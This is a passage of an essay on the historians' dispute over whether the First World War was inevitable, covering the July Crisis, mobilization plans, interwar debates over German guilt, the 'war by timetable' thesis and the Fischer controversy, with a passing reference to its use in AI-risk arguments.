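# Was the First World War inevitable? The historians' dispute and its use in arguments about AI risk

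## The July Crisis of 1914 and what "inevitable" could mean

The First World War began in the summer of 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in Germany, Russia, France and Britain within about a week. It lasted until November 1918 and killed some 14.7 million people, according to one estimate reported in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (Hamilton and Herwig, 2004). Historians call the five weeks from the assassination of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo on 28 June to the declarations of war in early August the July Crisis. For more than a century they have argued about whether those weeks could have ended differently. Some trace the war to conditions that every government faced, others to decisions that particular people could have made differently. Political scientists also test their theories of conflict on 1914, and some writers on AI risk cite it as a catastrophe that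 grew out of competition between states without anybody planning it.

### The powers and the people who decided

Five great powers went to war that summer: Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. Italy, the weakest of the great powers, stayed out until 1915. Serbia was a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border that had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Its nationalists wanted to unite with the Serbs under Austro-Hungarian rule, many of whom lived in Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, including the Serbs.

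The powers had formed two loose groups by treaty. Germany had promised in 1879 to fight for Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked it, and Italy joined the two of them in the Triple Alliance of 1882. France and Russia, allies since the early 1890s, had promised to help each other against a German attack. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Contemporaries called this alignment the Triple Entente, but Britain had not promised either partner that it would fight. The continental treaties were defensive on paper. As Kronenbitter argues in *Alliance System 1914* (2019), leaders worried less about the treaties' rigidity than about whether their partners would honour them. Austria-Hungary had particular reason to worry about Germany. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who made the 1879 treaty, had held that it covered only Austrian moves that Germany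 approved beforehand, and in the winter of 1912–1913 Germany had withheld its backing as a confrontation with Russia intensified. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary asked for Germany's backing before it acted.

Hamilton and Herwig estimate that only five, eight or perhaps ten people made the decisions in each capital. In Berlin the main decision-makers were Kaiser Wilhelm II, who held the constitutional power to declare war with the consent of the upper house; Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor; and General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff. In Vienna the aged Emperor Franz Joseph relied on his foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, and his chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, who had wanted a war with Serbia for years. Tsar Nicholas II and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, decided for Russia. President Raymond Poincaré dominated French policy. In London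 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, needed a majority in a divided cabinet to do anything decisive.

### Mobilization, and why Germany planned to attack France first

In peacetime, a European army was much smaller than the force it planned to fight with. Many of its wartime soldiers would be reservists, civilians who had completed their military service. Mobilization meant calling them up, equipping them and moving the army by rail to its war positions. A general mobilization covered the whole army, while a partial one covered only some districts or the forces needed against one opponent. Governments could also take pre-mobilization measures, such as recalling officers from leave, so that the army could mobilize faster later.

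Mobilization was slow, and staffs counted it in days. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), the Russian General Staff estimated in 1913 that its own army needed thirteen to fifteen days, while the Germans could be ready against Russia within twelve and the Austrians within sixteen. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, records that reservists in Austria-Hungary had the first day free to put their private affairs in order. Planners had settled almost everything in advance. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, in German History in Documents and Images, is two sentences long. One tells the army and navy to make ready according to the existing plans, and the other sets 2 August as the first day.

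Under Germany's plan, a war that started over Serbia and brought in Russia would begin, for most German soldiers, with a march into Belgium. Stein explains the reasoning in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021). The General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together and did not think Germany could win a long war on two fronts. Geography ruled out a quick victory over Russia, but France was closer and smaller. In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, therefore proposed to send the German armies through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border fortresses, and to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then turn east, where the Russians, still weak from defeat by Japan and from revolution, would have been slow to assemble.

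Moltke left the Netherlands out and kept the basic idea. In 1913 he also dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, and from then on Germany had no plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first. Meanwhile the Russians were learning to mobilize faster, which undercut the timetable. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia's strength would leave Germany little chance of winning. In December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". A preventive war is one that a government starts because it expects to fight a later one on worse terms.

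### The crisis in outline

Historians disagree about motives far more than about dates. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, an article in 1914-1918-Online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, gives most of the sequence of events.

- 28 June: Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. A secret society of Serbian officers had helped to arm him, without the Serbian government's sanction.
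- 5 July: Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg assured Vienna's envoys that Germany would support Austria-Hungary whatever it did about Serbia. This promise is the "blank cheque".
- 7 July: Ministers in Vienna agreed, over the objections of the Hungarian prime minister István Tisza, to make demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They then held the demands back until Poincaré was leaving St Petersburg after a state visit, so that the French and Russian leaders could not discuss them face to face.
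- 23 July: At six in the evening Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, with forty-eight hours to reply.
- 24–26 July: Russian ministers decided to seek permission for a partial mobilization, and Russia began pre-mobilization measures. On 25 July Serbia accepted almost all the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations and ordered mobilization against Serbia the same day.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. The bombardment of Belgrade followed.
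- 30 July: Nicholas approved general mobilization, having drawn back from it the night before.
- 31 July: Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization, and Germany demanded that Russia halt its own.
- 1 August: Germany ordered general mobilization and declared war on Russia. France mobilized as well.
- 2–3 August: German troops entered Luxembourg, and Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

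Diplomacy continued throughout the crisis. Grey repeatedly proposed a conference, which Berlin half-heartedly supported and Vienna ignored. At least at the start, Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia that the other great powers stayed out of. On 5 July the German leaders assumed that Vienna would strike at once and that Russia was not ready to fight, as Mulligan explains in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (2015). They accepted the risk of a European war but did not think such a war probable. When it became probable late in the month, Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg tried and failed to qualify their promise to support Austria-Hungary.

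### Structure, contingency and necessary conditions

Scholars use the word "structure" for the conditions that all leaders faced and none could change alone, including alliances, railways, geography and the growth of Russian power. In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez describe structure as the source of the incentives and constraints that shape leaders' choices. On that description leaders still have to choose, and much of the dispute is about how much freedom they had.

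An outcome is contingent if it depends on events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. The standard example is the archduke's murder. An earlier attacker's bomb had bounced off his car that morning, and his hosts changed the route, but apparently nobody told the driver of the leading car. He took the old turning, the convoy had to reverse, and the archduke's car stopped a few metres from Princip. *Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, points out that such murders have no regular tendency to start wars. Hamilton and Herwig also find contingency in how governments decided on war, because when a handful of people decide, one person's bad information or weak nerves can change the result. The Tsar and the Kaiser both said no to war during the crisis, but their advisers persuaded them to change their minds.

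A necessary condition is something without which the outcome would not have occurred. Calling a cause necessary is therefore a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened if some event or choice had been different, as Goertz and Levy stress in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005). Levy's necessary conditions for 1914 include German support for Austria-Hungary, without which he thinks there would have been no war of any kind that year, and some form of Russian mobilization, without which Germany would not have mobilized. Neither was enough by itself. An accident and a structural fact can both be necessary for the same war, so showing that there would have been no war in 1914 without Sarajevo does not show that the alliances were unimportant. If the war was overdetermined, however, several separate sets of conditions were each sufficient to produce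 it, and removing a cause from one set would not have prevented it.

### Four claims inside one word

Mombauer, in the 1914-1918-Online article, writes that "a European war was not inevitable". She also writes that every great-power government feared that a major war was inevitable at some point in the near future. Both statements can be true, since the leaders may simply have been wrong. They may also have been talking about a different war, or a longer stretch of time. At least four claims go under the word:

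1. This war had to come in 1914.
2. Some general European war had to come within a few years, whether or not this one did.
3. Once the armies mobilized, leaders could no longer stop.
4. Structure made war more likely without deciding whether it came.

The last of these is not strictly a claim of inevitability, though people tend to retreat to it when pressed on the others.

The boldest claim, that this war had to come in 1914, is also the easiest to challenge. It fails if a single necessary step could easily have gone the other way, for example if the driver had known the new route or the Kaiser had told Vienna to wait. Levy and Vasquez also note that many of the supposed causes, such as the opposed alliances and the strategic rivalries, had been in place for years, through crises in 1905, 1908–1909, 1911 and 1912–1913 that did not end in general war. If those causes were sufficient, one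 of the earlier crises should have started the war. A defender therefore has to find something new in 1914 that made the difference. One candidate is the death of Franz Ferdinand, who had himself opposed war with Serbia, but that is hardly a structural cause. The claim also has to specify when the war became inevitable, since a war can be avoidable on 28 June and all but certain by the evening of 1 August.

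None of this refutes the claim that some general war had to come within a few years. Its defenders can grant that Sarajevo was a fluke and say that another incident would have started the war. Evidence that the pressure for war was easing, or that leaders would have let the next chance pass, would count against them. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues, in Goertz and Levy's summary, that without the war of 1914 Germany would within three years have been too weak to fight on two fronts, and so might have stayed at peace. Levy replies that German leaders foresaw this and would have found another pretext while they could still fight. Germany's earlier record favours Lebow somewhat, because its generals had called for preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and Stein notes that the political leaders turned them down without difficulty. But none of those leaders faced the Russian army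 that Moltke expected for 1917.

A war may also be inevitable in the sense that one government has resolved to start it, though a change of government could have prevented it. The First World War was "structurally inevitable" only if the conditions of 1914 would have produced it regardless of what particular leaders did or which incident set it off.

The claim about mobilization covers only the last days of the crisis, so it allows that war was easy to avoid on 20 July. It usually goes with the idea of an inadvertent war, one that no government wanted and that came because leaders lost control of events. Some evidence that governments could halt their armies or hold them in place counts against the claim. In the last days of the crisis, Poincaré insisted on keeping French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray clash could make France look like the aggressor, as Mulligan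 relates in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016). And when the German government briefly believed that Britain might stay neutral, it tried to send its troops only to the east. But the German ambassador in London had misunderstood the British position, so the episode is a poor test of whether the change could have worked. Even if the claim is true, the war may not have been inadvertent. If leaders knew beforehand that mobilizing meant war, then they chose war when they ordered mobilization.

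The modest claim, that structural pressures made war more likely, is the hardest to test because we cannot tell from a single war how likely it was. The claim would be too weak if evidence showed that war would have come even with quite different leaders and incidents, and too strong if the supposed pressures worked for peace as often as for war. There is a good deal of evidence of the second kind about alliances. Kronenbitter credits them with helping to calm the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912–1913, but finds that in July 1914 governments had less room to compromise because they wanted to hold their alliances together. Anyone who argues that the alliance system made war more likely has to account for both effects.

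## From German guilt to a war nobody chose, 1919 to 1969

In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for the loss and damage the Allies had suffered in a war "imposed upon them by the aggression of Germany and her allies". The American delegation inserted the clause, and John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, played a central part in drafting it. According to Mulligan's survey of the historiography in 1914-1918-online, the Americans wanted reparations to rest on a legal claim and not just on victory. The article does not contain the word "guilt". Germany's foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, introduced the word when he received the draft and denounced the "war guilt clause", and a matter of legal liability became one of national honour.

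### The campaign against Article 231

The German Foreign Office set up a special section to attack the clause. It paid for journals and lecture tours, particularly in the United States, and funded some foreign historians. One of them was William Dawson, a British writer who had argued during the war that Prussian militarism was its root cause. He now stressed the anarchy of the pre-war order, in which no authority stood above the states. Many historians agreed with their own foreign ministries without being paid. Even the sceptics had to work from the documents the ministries chose to publish.

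Opponents of the war in several countries were already blaming the system while the fighting was still going on. In Britain, E. D. Morel and the Union of Democratic Control blamed secret diplomacy and wanted parliament to control foreign policy. The socialists who met at Zimmerwald in Switzerland in September 1915 set aside the question of "immediate responsibility" and blamed imperialism. G. Lowes Dickinson, in *The European Anarchy*, traced the trouble to the emergence of the sovereign state at the end of the fifteenth century and proposed an international league. All of them wanted to change the system, whereas the German government, which took up much the same diagnosis in the 1920s, mainly wanted to change the Treaty of Versailles.

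The most lasting product of the campaign was an edition of diplomatic papers in more than forty volumes, *Die Grosse Politik der europäischen Kabinette*. It leaves out some of the Kaiser's more revealing marginal notes and contains falsified documents. Other governments felt they had to reply. In 1926 the French ambassador in Berlin warned his prime minister that France would lose the contest for world opinion unless it published too. Harold Temperley, who worked on the British series, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." Soviet editors picked papers that would damage all the great powers, including the fallen tsarist government. Their volumes were translated into German but not into English or French. A German loan paid for the eight Austro-Hungarian volumes.

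The scope of these collections probably mattered as much as the tampering. The German and French editors began with the aftermath of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–1871, so a historian who read the volumes in order met four decades of rivalry before reaching Sarajevo. Mulligan points out that this encouraged a story in which a flawed international order made war likely. The collections also came overwhelmingly from foreign ministries, so historians who relied on them tended to assume that diplomats had made the important decisions. They also had much less evidence of what the generals had planned or told the politicians.

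### Fay and Schmitt

By the late 1920s American historians were prominent in the debate. In *The Origins of the World War*, Sidney Fay (1928) named five underlying causes: secret alliances, militarism, nationalism, economic imperialism and the newspaper press. He thought the alliances were the most important. His conclusion, however, is mostly about what particular governments did.

Fay held Austria-Hungary more responsible than any other power for the war's immediate origin, because Berchtold wrote the ultimatum hoping that Serbia would reject it and then hurried into war to forestall mediation. Fay thought Germany "did not plot a European War", but gave Vienna a free hand and tried to restrain it too late. Russia ordered general mobilization while Germany was still pressing Vienna to accept mediation, and Fay thought this step "finally rendered the European War inevitable". He believed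 even Grey could probably have prevented the war, either by warning Germany early that Britain would fight or by warning France and Russia that it would not. A divided cabinet kept Grey from giving the first warning, and he would not risk the entente by giving the second. Fay concluded that responsibility was divided and that the Versailles verdict, which he took to be that Germany and its allies were *solely* responsible, was "historically unsound". Article 231 does not contain the word "solely", though it comes close by describing a war "imposed" by one side's aggression.

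Fay is known as the historian of underlying causes, but he doubted that all of them together would have led to war without the assassination. He therefore did not believe that they had made the war of 1914 inevitable. He was less sure about the longer run. He wrote that if Russia had let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, it would certainly have found a pretext to reverse the result within two or three years, once its army reforms were complete. This is close to the view that a general war would have broken out sooner or later.

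Bernadotte Schmitt made the case for German responsibility in *The Coming of the War, 1914* (1930). He thought the decisive step was the blank cheque, which German leaders gave knowing that it might mean war with Russia. Pierre Renouvin, a leading French diplomatic historian who had lost his left arm in the war, similarly thought that the decisive factor was German and Austrian willingness to risk war rather than the Russian mobilization of 30 July. But he also warned his colleagues against creating a dogma, and said that historians should explain events instead of assigning responsibility.

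It always troubled Schmitt, he wrote later, that he and Fay had reached quite different interpretations from the same documents and memoirs. The two men mostly agreed about who had done what and when, but disagreed about whether the German promise or the Russian mobilization deserved more of the blame. If there would have been no war without both, as Levy's analysis of necessary conditions suggests, more documents would not have settled that disagreement.

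### Lloyd George and the 1930s consensus

Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), describes how a more conciliatory consensus took over by the 1930s. It blamed impersonal forces instead of German decision-makers, and most people could accept it. She sums it up with a quotation from David Lloyd George, chancellor of the exchequer in July 1914 and later Britain's wartime prime minister. Lloyd George (1933), in *War Memoirs of David Lloyd George 1914-1915*, wrote that the nations "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war". Newspapers ran the memoirs in instalments, and by late July 1933, some weeks before the book came out, New Zealand's Evening Post had used "slithered" in a headline (*Into War*, 1933).

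In context, the sentence is mainly about surprise. Lloyd George has just described people all over Europe bringing in their hay in early July with no idea that they would be soldiers within a month. His account of the leaders is much less forgiving than the famous phrase suggests. He wrote that none of them wanted a war on that scale, except possibly Berchtold, the person he held most responsible. But he also thought that military opinion in Germany had probably been a decisive factor, and that the German General Staff had used a "little war" against Serbia as bait to land a great one. He believed that a Bismarck or a Disraeli would have kept the peace. He still held most of the men in charge responsible for the war, and wrote that if he were on a jury, he would convict them of manslaughter rather than murder.

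Lloyd George was hardly neutral either. He had been a minister in the British cabinet, which by his own account did not discuss the European crisis until 24 July because it was busy with Ireland. He therefore had obvious reasons to blame the war on general muddle.

His chapter also contains an early version of the argument about timetables. When the Kaiser asked whether the army could concentrate on Russia and leave Belgium alone, Moltke told him it was too late. According to Lloyd George, the Tsar was willing to cancel his mobilization until his generals told him that the technical difficulties could not be overcome.

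### Albertini's evidence

Writers who took up that argument after 1945 had a far better source than Lloyd George's memory. Luigi Albertini, a former editor of the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, spent his last years on an enormous study of the war's origins, with help from the paper's former foreign correspondent Luciano Magrini. It appeared in Italian in 1942–1943, after his death, and in English in the 1950s. The New York Review of Books describes it as the culmination of the first phase of reflection on the war. Albertini went through the crisis decision by decision, comparing the published documents and memoirs, and later historians used his work for the details even when they rejected his conclusions.

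Albertini saw the crisis as a "chain of recklessness and error". The leaders in Berlin and Vienna had hoped for a local war and accepted the risk of a general one. Sazonov had misunderstood the mobilization plans, and Grey had failed to warn Germany clearly enough. But Albertini placed the "final, definite responsibility" on the German military planners, because their mobilization plan ensured war. His volumes therefore contain much of the material for arguing that military plans had overpowered the politicians, but they also show that the politicians had been reckless for weeks before the plans came into play.

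In the early 1950s, as France and Germany were learning to cooperate, a commission of historians from both countries gave the interwar view something like official approval by recommending it for school textbooks. Its members included Renouvin and the conservative German Gerhard Ritter, who was also writing a long history of German militarism. Ritter regarded the Schlieffen Plan as the triumph of military technique over political judgement, and he criticized Bethmann Hollweg for accepting it without question. But he denied that Germany's leaders had sought war, as he needed to do if he was to separate the older conservative Germany from Hitler's.

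### "War by timetable"

Fritz Fischer attacked this consensus in 1961, and within a decade or so most historians had given it up. Meanwhile, the public was getting a simpler and stronger version of it. Barbara Tuchman, an American popular historian, published *The Guns of August* in February 1962. It won a Pulitzer Prize and spent forty-two weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Humanities' *The Dramatist* (2012). Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, used 1914 as a case in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) reprints long extracts from the book. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the thesis its name. In 1954 he had blamed the war on the incompetence of Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg and the ambitions of the German generals, but his short illustrated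 book *War by Time-Table* (1969) gave the railways a much larger part.

Put together, their argument has three steps:

1. Armies mobilized by rail, on schedules so intricate that nobody could stop or redirect them without chaos.
2. The army that was ready first would have a great advantage, so no government could safely wait while a neighbour mobilized.
3. Once one power mobilized, the others therefore had to follow, and leaders who still wanted peace could no longer get it.

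Tuchman is strongest on the railway schedules. One German army corps, out of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. In her best scene, the Kaiser appeals to Moltke at the last minute, on 1 August, to send the whole army east. Moltke answers that the deployment of millions "cannot be improvised". In her telling, he is picturing 11,000 trains in a tangle. Schelling compares the problem to rush hour at Grand Central Station, where any slowdown delays everything behind it.

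Schelling is mainly interested in the advantage of moving first, which he explains more carefully than the other two do. In 1914 a country took the same steps to guard against a war as to start one, so its neighbours could not tell a precaution from an attack. In his example, full mobilization might have been a prudent defence for Russia against Germany, but it would threaten Germany and might make it mobilize in return. Mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would not threaten Germany, but the Russians could not convert this into full mobilization, so they would be exposed if Germany attacked. A sensible government that prefers peace may still mobilize because it fears that the other side is about to, and its preparations then give the other side the same reason. Schelling adds that if the continental powers had been islands, as Britain was, an invader would have had to cross open water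 against a prepared defender, and waiting would have been safe. His explanation is therefore structural, since it depends on geography and technology and would apply to almost any set of leaders.

Tuchman and Taylor say more about leaders losing control. Tuchman describes general staffs, "goaded by their relentless timetables", pounding the table for the signal to move, while heads of state try to back away and the "pull of military schedules" drags them forward. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Taylor says the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick uses that sentence in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* to introduce a talk at Britain's National Archives.

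The people who made this thesis popular were all less fatalistic than the thesis itself. Taylor wrote, in a passage that Fox (1970) highlighted in *War By Timetable*, a review of the book for a student newspaper, that the war came about "not because it was inevitable" but because Europe's leaders had no better idea. He blamed a failure of intelligence, courage and goodwill. According to Humanities, Tuchman saw people with their ambitions and prejudices at work, not overarching systems. Schelling thought that leaders who understood the mechanism in advance could do a great deal about it.

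The argument from mobilization schedules also leaves most of July unexplained, because the schedules could not constrain anyone until some country mobilized. Tuchman chose to omit the quarrel between Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, and she covers the period from the assassination to the end of July in about a paragraph. A reader who starts on 1 August sees leaders with hardly any choices left because of decisions they had already made in July. Whether they were really as helpless in those last days as she and Taylor believed is a separate question, which Marc Trachtenberg later investigated in the archives.

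### An appealing story in the nuclear age

According to The Past's *War Classics*, President Kennedy read *The Guns of August* in the spring of 1962 and pressed it on colleagues and on the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. In October, with Soviet missiles in Cuba, he told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that let anyone write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". He concluded that he should leave his opponent room to move. Taylor also had nuclear weapons in mind when he wrote of 1914 that "the deterrent failed to deter", adding that there was a contemporary moral for those who liked to find one.

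Schelling pointed out that bombers that take off on a warning of attack cannot circle for long. If their commanders call them back, they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and are easier to destroy than before they left. A missile that takes an hour to fuel and cannot stay fuelled raises the same difficulty. In both cases, preparing to strike puts leaders under pressure to do so before their forces lose readiness, much as he believed mobilization had done in 1914. He proposed building forces that could survive a first strike, so that both sides could safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

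This advice holds even if he was wrong about 1914, because vulnerable bombers are dangerous regardless of what the Russian General Staff could do with its trains. *The Great War*, a National Interest essay on the war's historians, calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but credits it with considerable value during the missile crisis.

By then many different groups had found the idea of a war that nobody chose useful. It helped German diplomats attack the treaty and British writers justify reconciliation with Germany. It cleared politicians in every capital of having wanted the war, and it gave French and German schoolteachers an account they could both teach. In the 1960s it suited anyone who feared that a nuclear war might start without either side intending it.

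All this is a good reason to check the evidence, some of which was doctored, but not a reason to think the conclusion false. The opposite conclusion was useful too, since the Allies based their claim to reparations on German responsibility. Pointing out who gained from a view therefore cannot refute it. Whether Moltke could have turned his trains round on 1 August does not depend on who would have liked the answer.

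## The Fischer controversy over German war aims

In 1961 Fritz Fischer, a Hamburg professor, published *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (roughly "reaching for world power"), a 900-page study of what Germany had wanted from the First World War. West German historians had largely accepted that their country started the Second World War, but most still held the interwar view that all the powers were at fault for the First. Fischer argued that the German government had wanted a war with Serbia, had knowingly risked a much larger one, and had then planned to dominate Europe.

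Fischer made further claims in a second book in 1969. Supporters and opponents tended to treat all his claims as a single "Fischer thesis", but the claims rest on different documents, and some have lasted much better than others.

### The book of 1961

Fischer's first book on the war (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, is more cautious about July 1914 than its reputation suggests. Fischer wrote that Germany "willed and coveted the Austro-Serbian war" and deliberately risked war with Russia and France, so its leaders bore a "substantial share" of the responsibility for the general war. He thought no government was free of blame, and he declined to judge the others. Bernadotte Schmitt had gone further in 1944, when he called Germany's primary responsibility "clear and overwhelming".

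For the crisis itself, Fischer relied largely on documents that specialists already knew. They show that the Kaiser, the generals and the Foreign Ministry pressed Vienna to strike quickly. He also cited Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, who a few weeks into the war wanted to remind the Germans that Austria-Hungary had decided to fight because of their assurances. Imanuel Geiss, then one of Fischer's doctoral students, remembered dictating the crucial opening chapter with Albertini's three volumes on his lap. *The Fischer Controversy Fifty Years On* (Mombauer 2012) reports Geiss's account, which was read out at a conference.

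In the 1950s Fischer gained access to the East German archives at Potsdam, where he found the German government's wartime plans for annexations. Volker Berghahn writes in an obituary of Fischer for the American Historical Association that the scale of these plans led him to suspect that Germany had started the war to carry them out.

The best known of the plans is the September Programme, which Bethmann Hollweg composed on 9 September 1914, at the height of the Battle of the Marne, when France seemed close to defeat. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), it proposed a customs and trade association under German leadership that would make France economically dependent and include the Netherlands, Austria-Hungary, Sweden and Norway. Belgium would become a kind of vassal state. Germany would also acquire an empire in central Africa, though the chancellor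 did not specify exactly where, and he left the plans for Russia vague.

Fischer argued that the July Crisis made sense only as a link between these aims and Germany's "world policy", its pursuit since the mid-1890s of overseas power and a place beside Britain. But Bethmann wrote the programme about five weeks after the war began, when he expected to win. It is good evidence of what Germany would have done with a victory, but much weaker evidence of why its leaders risked war in July. 1914-1918-online describes it as a loose collection of demands from different groups, all of whom assumed that Germany would dominate the continent, and finds that specific territorial targets were not the decisive objective in the lead-up to the war.

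The American historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the same objection with an analogy in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). A man may smoke heavily, drink too much and have a bad heart, but none of that explains his death if he dies in a plane crash. Germany may have had very large ambitions before the war, but Fischer still had to connect them to the decisions of July 1914, and Trachtenberg finds no direct evidence in Fischer's books that does so.

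Fischer extended his claim of continuity to the Second World War. He thought Germany had started both wars with similar aims, and he compared the government's plans of 1914–1918 with Hitler's later conquests. The resemblance is strongest in the east, where the Pan-German League, a radical nationalist pressure group, wanted to move whole populations out and settle Germans in their place. But Bethmann despised the Pan-Germans, and the September Programme contains little about the east. The German leadership's plans for a vast eastern empire took shape mainly in 1918, after Russia had collapsed. That fits the view of Gerald Feldman, an American specialist on wartime Germany, who thought the war was an important break in German history.

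### The fight in West Germany

Gerhard Ritter, West Germany's most senior historian, accused Fischer of obscuring the nation's historical consciousness. In 1966 he wrote on a postcard that "that man" no longer existed for him as a colleague. Ritter had fought in the First World War, as had two of Fischer's other opponents, Egmont Zechlin and Hans Herzfeld, and all three had believed that they were defending their country. The book also appeared at a sensitive time, in the year that East Germany built the Berlin Wall and Israel tried Adolf Eichmann. The argument peaked in 1964, fifty years after the First World War began and twenty-five years after the Second. If Germany had started both wars for similar reasons, it was much harder to treat Hitler as an aberration.

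Some of Fischer's colleagues persuaded the government in Bonn to withdraw the money it had promised for his lecture tour of the United States. Angry American historians then found the money themselves. At home the weeklies *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit* supported him, and students filled the largest lecture hall in Hamburg. In televised debates he would pull another telegram or memorandum from his pocket to prove his point. His opponents' conduct won him a good deal of sympathy, and historians have since investigated his past membership of the Nazi party, but neither has any bearing on whether he read the telegrams correctly.

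### The "war council" and the domestic motive

Fischer answered his critics in 1969 with *War of Illusions*, which claimed that Germany's leaders had decided on war in December 1912 and spent the next year and a half preparing for it. This was a far stronger charge than a "substantial share" of responsibility, and it depended heavily on one entry in the diary of Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet. Few documents on imperial Germany have caused such a stir among historians, according to *Dress rehearsal in December*, an essay that Fischer's ally John Röhl dedicated to him.

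In *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Müller describes a Sunday morning meeting at the palace on 8 December, which Bethmann did not attend. The Kaiser had just learned from London that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Moltke made his remark about "the sooner, the better" at this meeting, but he also thought the government should first do more to make a war against Russia popular. Admiral Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could arm faster.

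Müller's account of the December 1912 meeting makes it unlikely that his superiors set a date for war there, although the timing fits Fischer's reading, since June 1914 was a year and a half later. The admiral ended by remarking that there were "almost no results". He also complained that Moltke wanted war soon and yet had not concluded that Germany should send Russia or France an ultimatum.

Fischer also claimed that Bethmann accepted the policy and told the Kaiser that the nation needed psychological preparation for a great war, citing a memorandum of 14 December 1912. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum and found that Bethmann had called the army's and navy's new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance, told the two ministers to keep their preparations from the public, and forbidden them to agitate in the press. Lothar Burchardt showed in 1968 that Germany did not prepare its economy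 for a long war either. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that it was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war. Almost all historians eventually gave up the idea that those at the meeting had decided on war. In 1988 Fischer denied that he had ever held it, but Trachtenberg quotes passages from the 1969 book in which he plainly did.

The entry still shows that, eighteen months before Sarajevo, the chief of the General Staff was telling the Kaiser that Germany should fight soon because its position was getting worse.

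In *War of Illusions*, Fischer also argued that the German elite had a domestic motive for war. He wrote that the government wanted to strengthen the ruling classes through a successful foreign policy, and that people hoped a war would resolve growing social tensions. Other German historians, led by Hans-Ulrich Wehler, were developing a similar theory they called social imperialism. There is evidence that some conservatives thought this way, particularly after the 1912 elections, but much less that the decision-makers did. In early June 1914 Bethmann told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and bring down many thrones. When he heard that a conservative leader expected war to restore patriarchal order, he called the idea nonsense.

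Fischer himself had reported the June conversation in 1961 and concluded that Bethmann took the risk of war on military and diplomatic grounds. His first book therefore contains some of the best evidence against the domestic argument of his second. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched the German archives and found no document in which business leaders called for war. By the early 1990s few historians still explained German policy this way.

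### Riezler's diary and the calculated risk

Bethmann's papers burned in 1945, so for his thinking in July 1914 historians depend heavily on the diary in which Kurt Riezler, his young assistant, recorded their conversations. Karl Dietrich Erdmann published extracts in 1964. Fischer cited them in the English edition of his book as "irrefutable proof" that Bethmann had been ready for war.

The diary's authenticity later became controversial, and Fischer took an active part in the dispute. Even if every word is genuine, the diary has gaps. Riezler took no notes at the climax of the crisis and summarized those days two weeks later, after the war had begun. But other evidence also suggests that Bethmann knowingly took a great risk. In February 1918, after leaving office, Bethmann told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the generals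 had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years' time.

Konrad Jarausch, who had read Riezler's unpublished diary with his daughter's permission, used it to work out a position between Fischer and his opponents. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) reconstructs Bethmann's reasoning when he gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque. Bethmann thought Russia was growing so fast that Germany's position would soon be untenable, and he had heard rumours of naval talks between Britain and Russia. He also expected trouble with Austria-Hungary, Germany's last important ally, whatever he did. If he encouraged the Austrians, they would say Germany had pushed them into war, and if he held them back, they would say Germany had deserted them and would turn to the western powers.

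He saw three possible outcomes:

- **A local war.** Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia quickly while the others stood aside. Russia would lose prestige in the Balkans, and France and Britain might fall out with it. This was the outcome he wanted.
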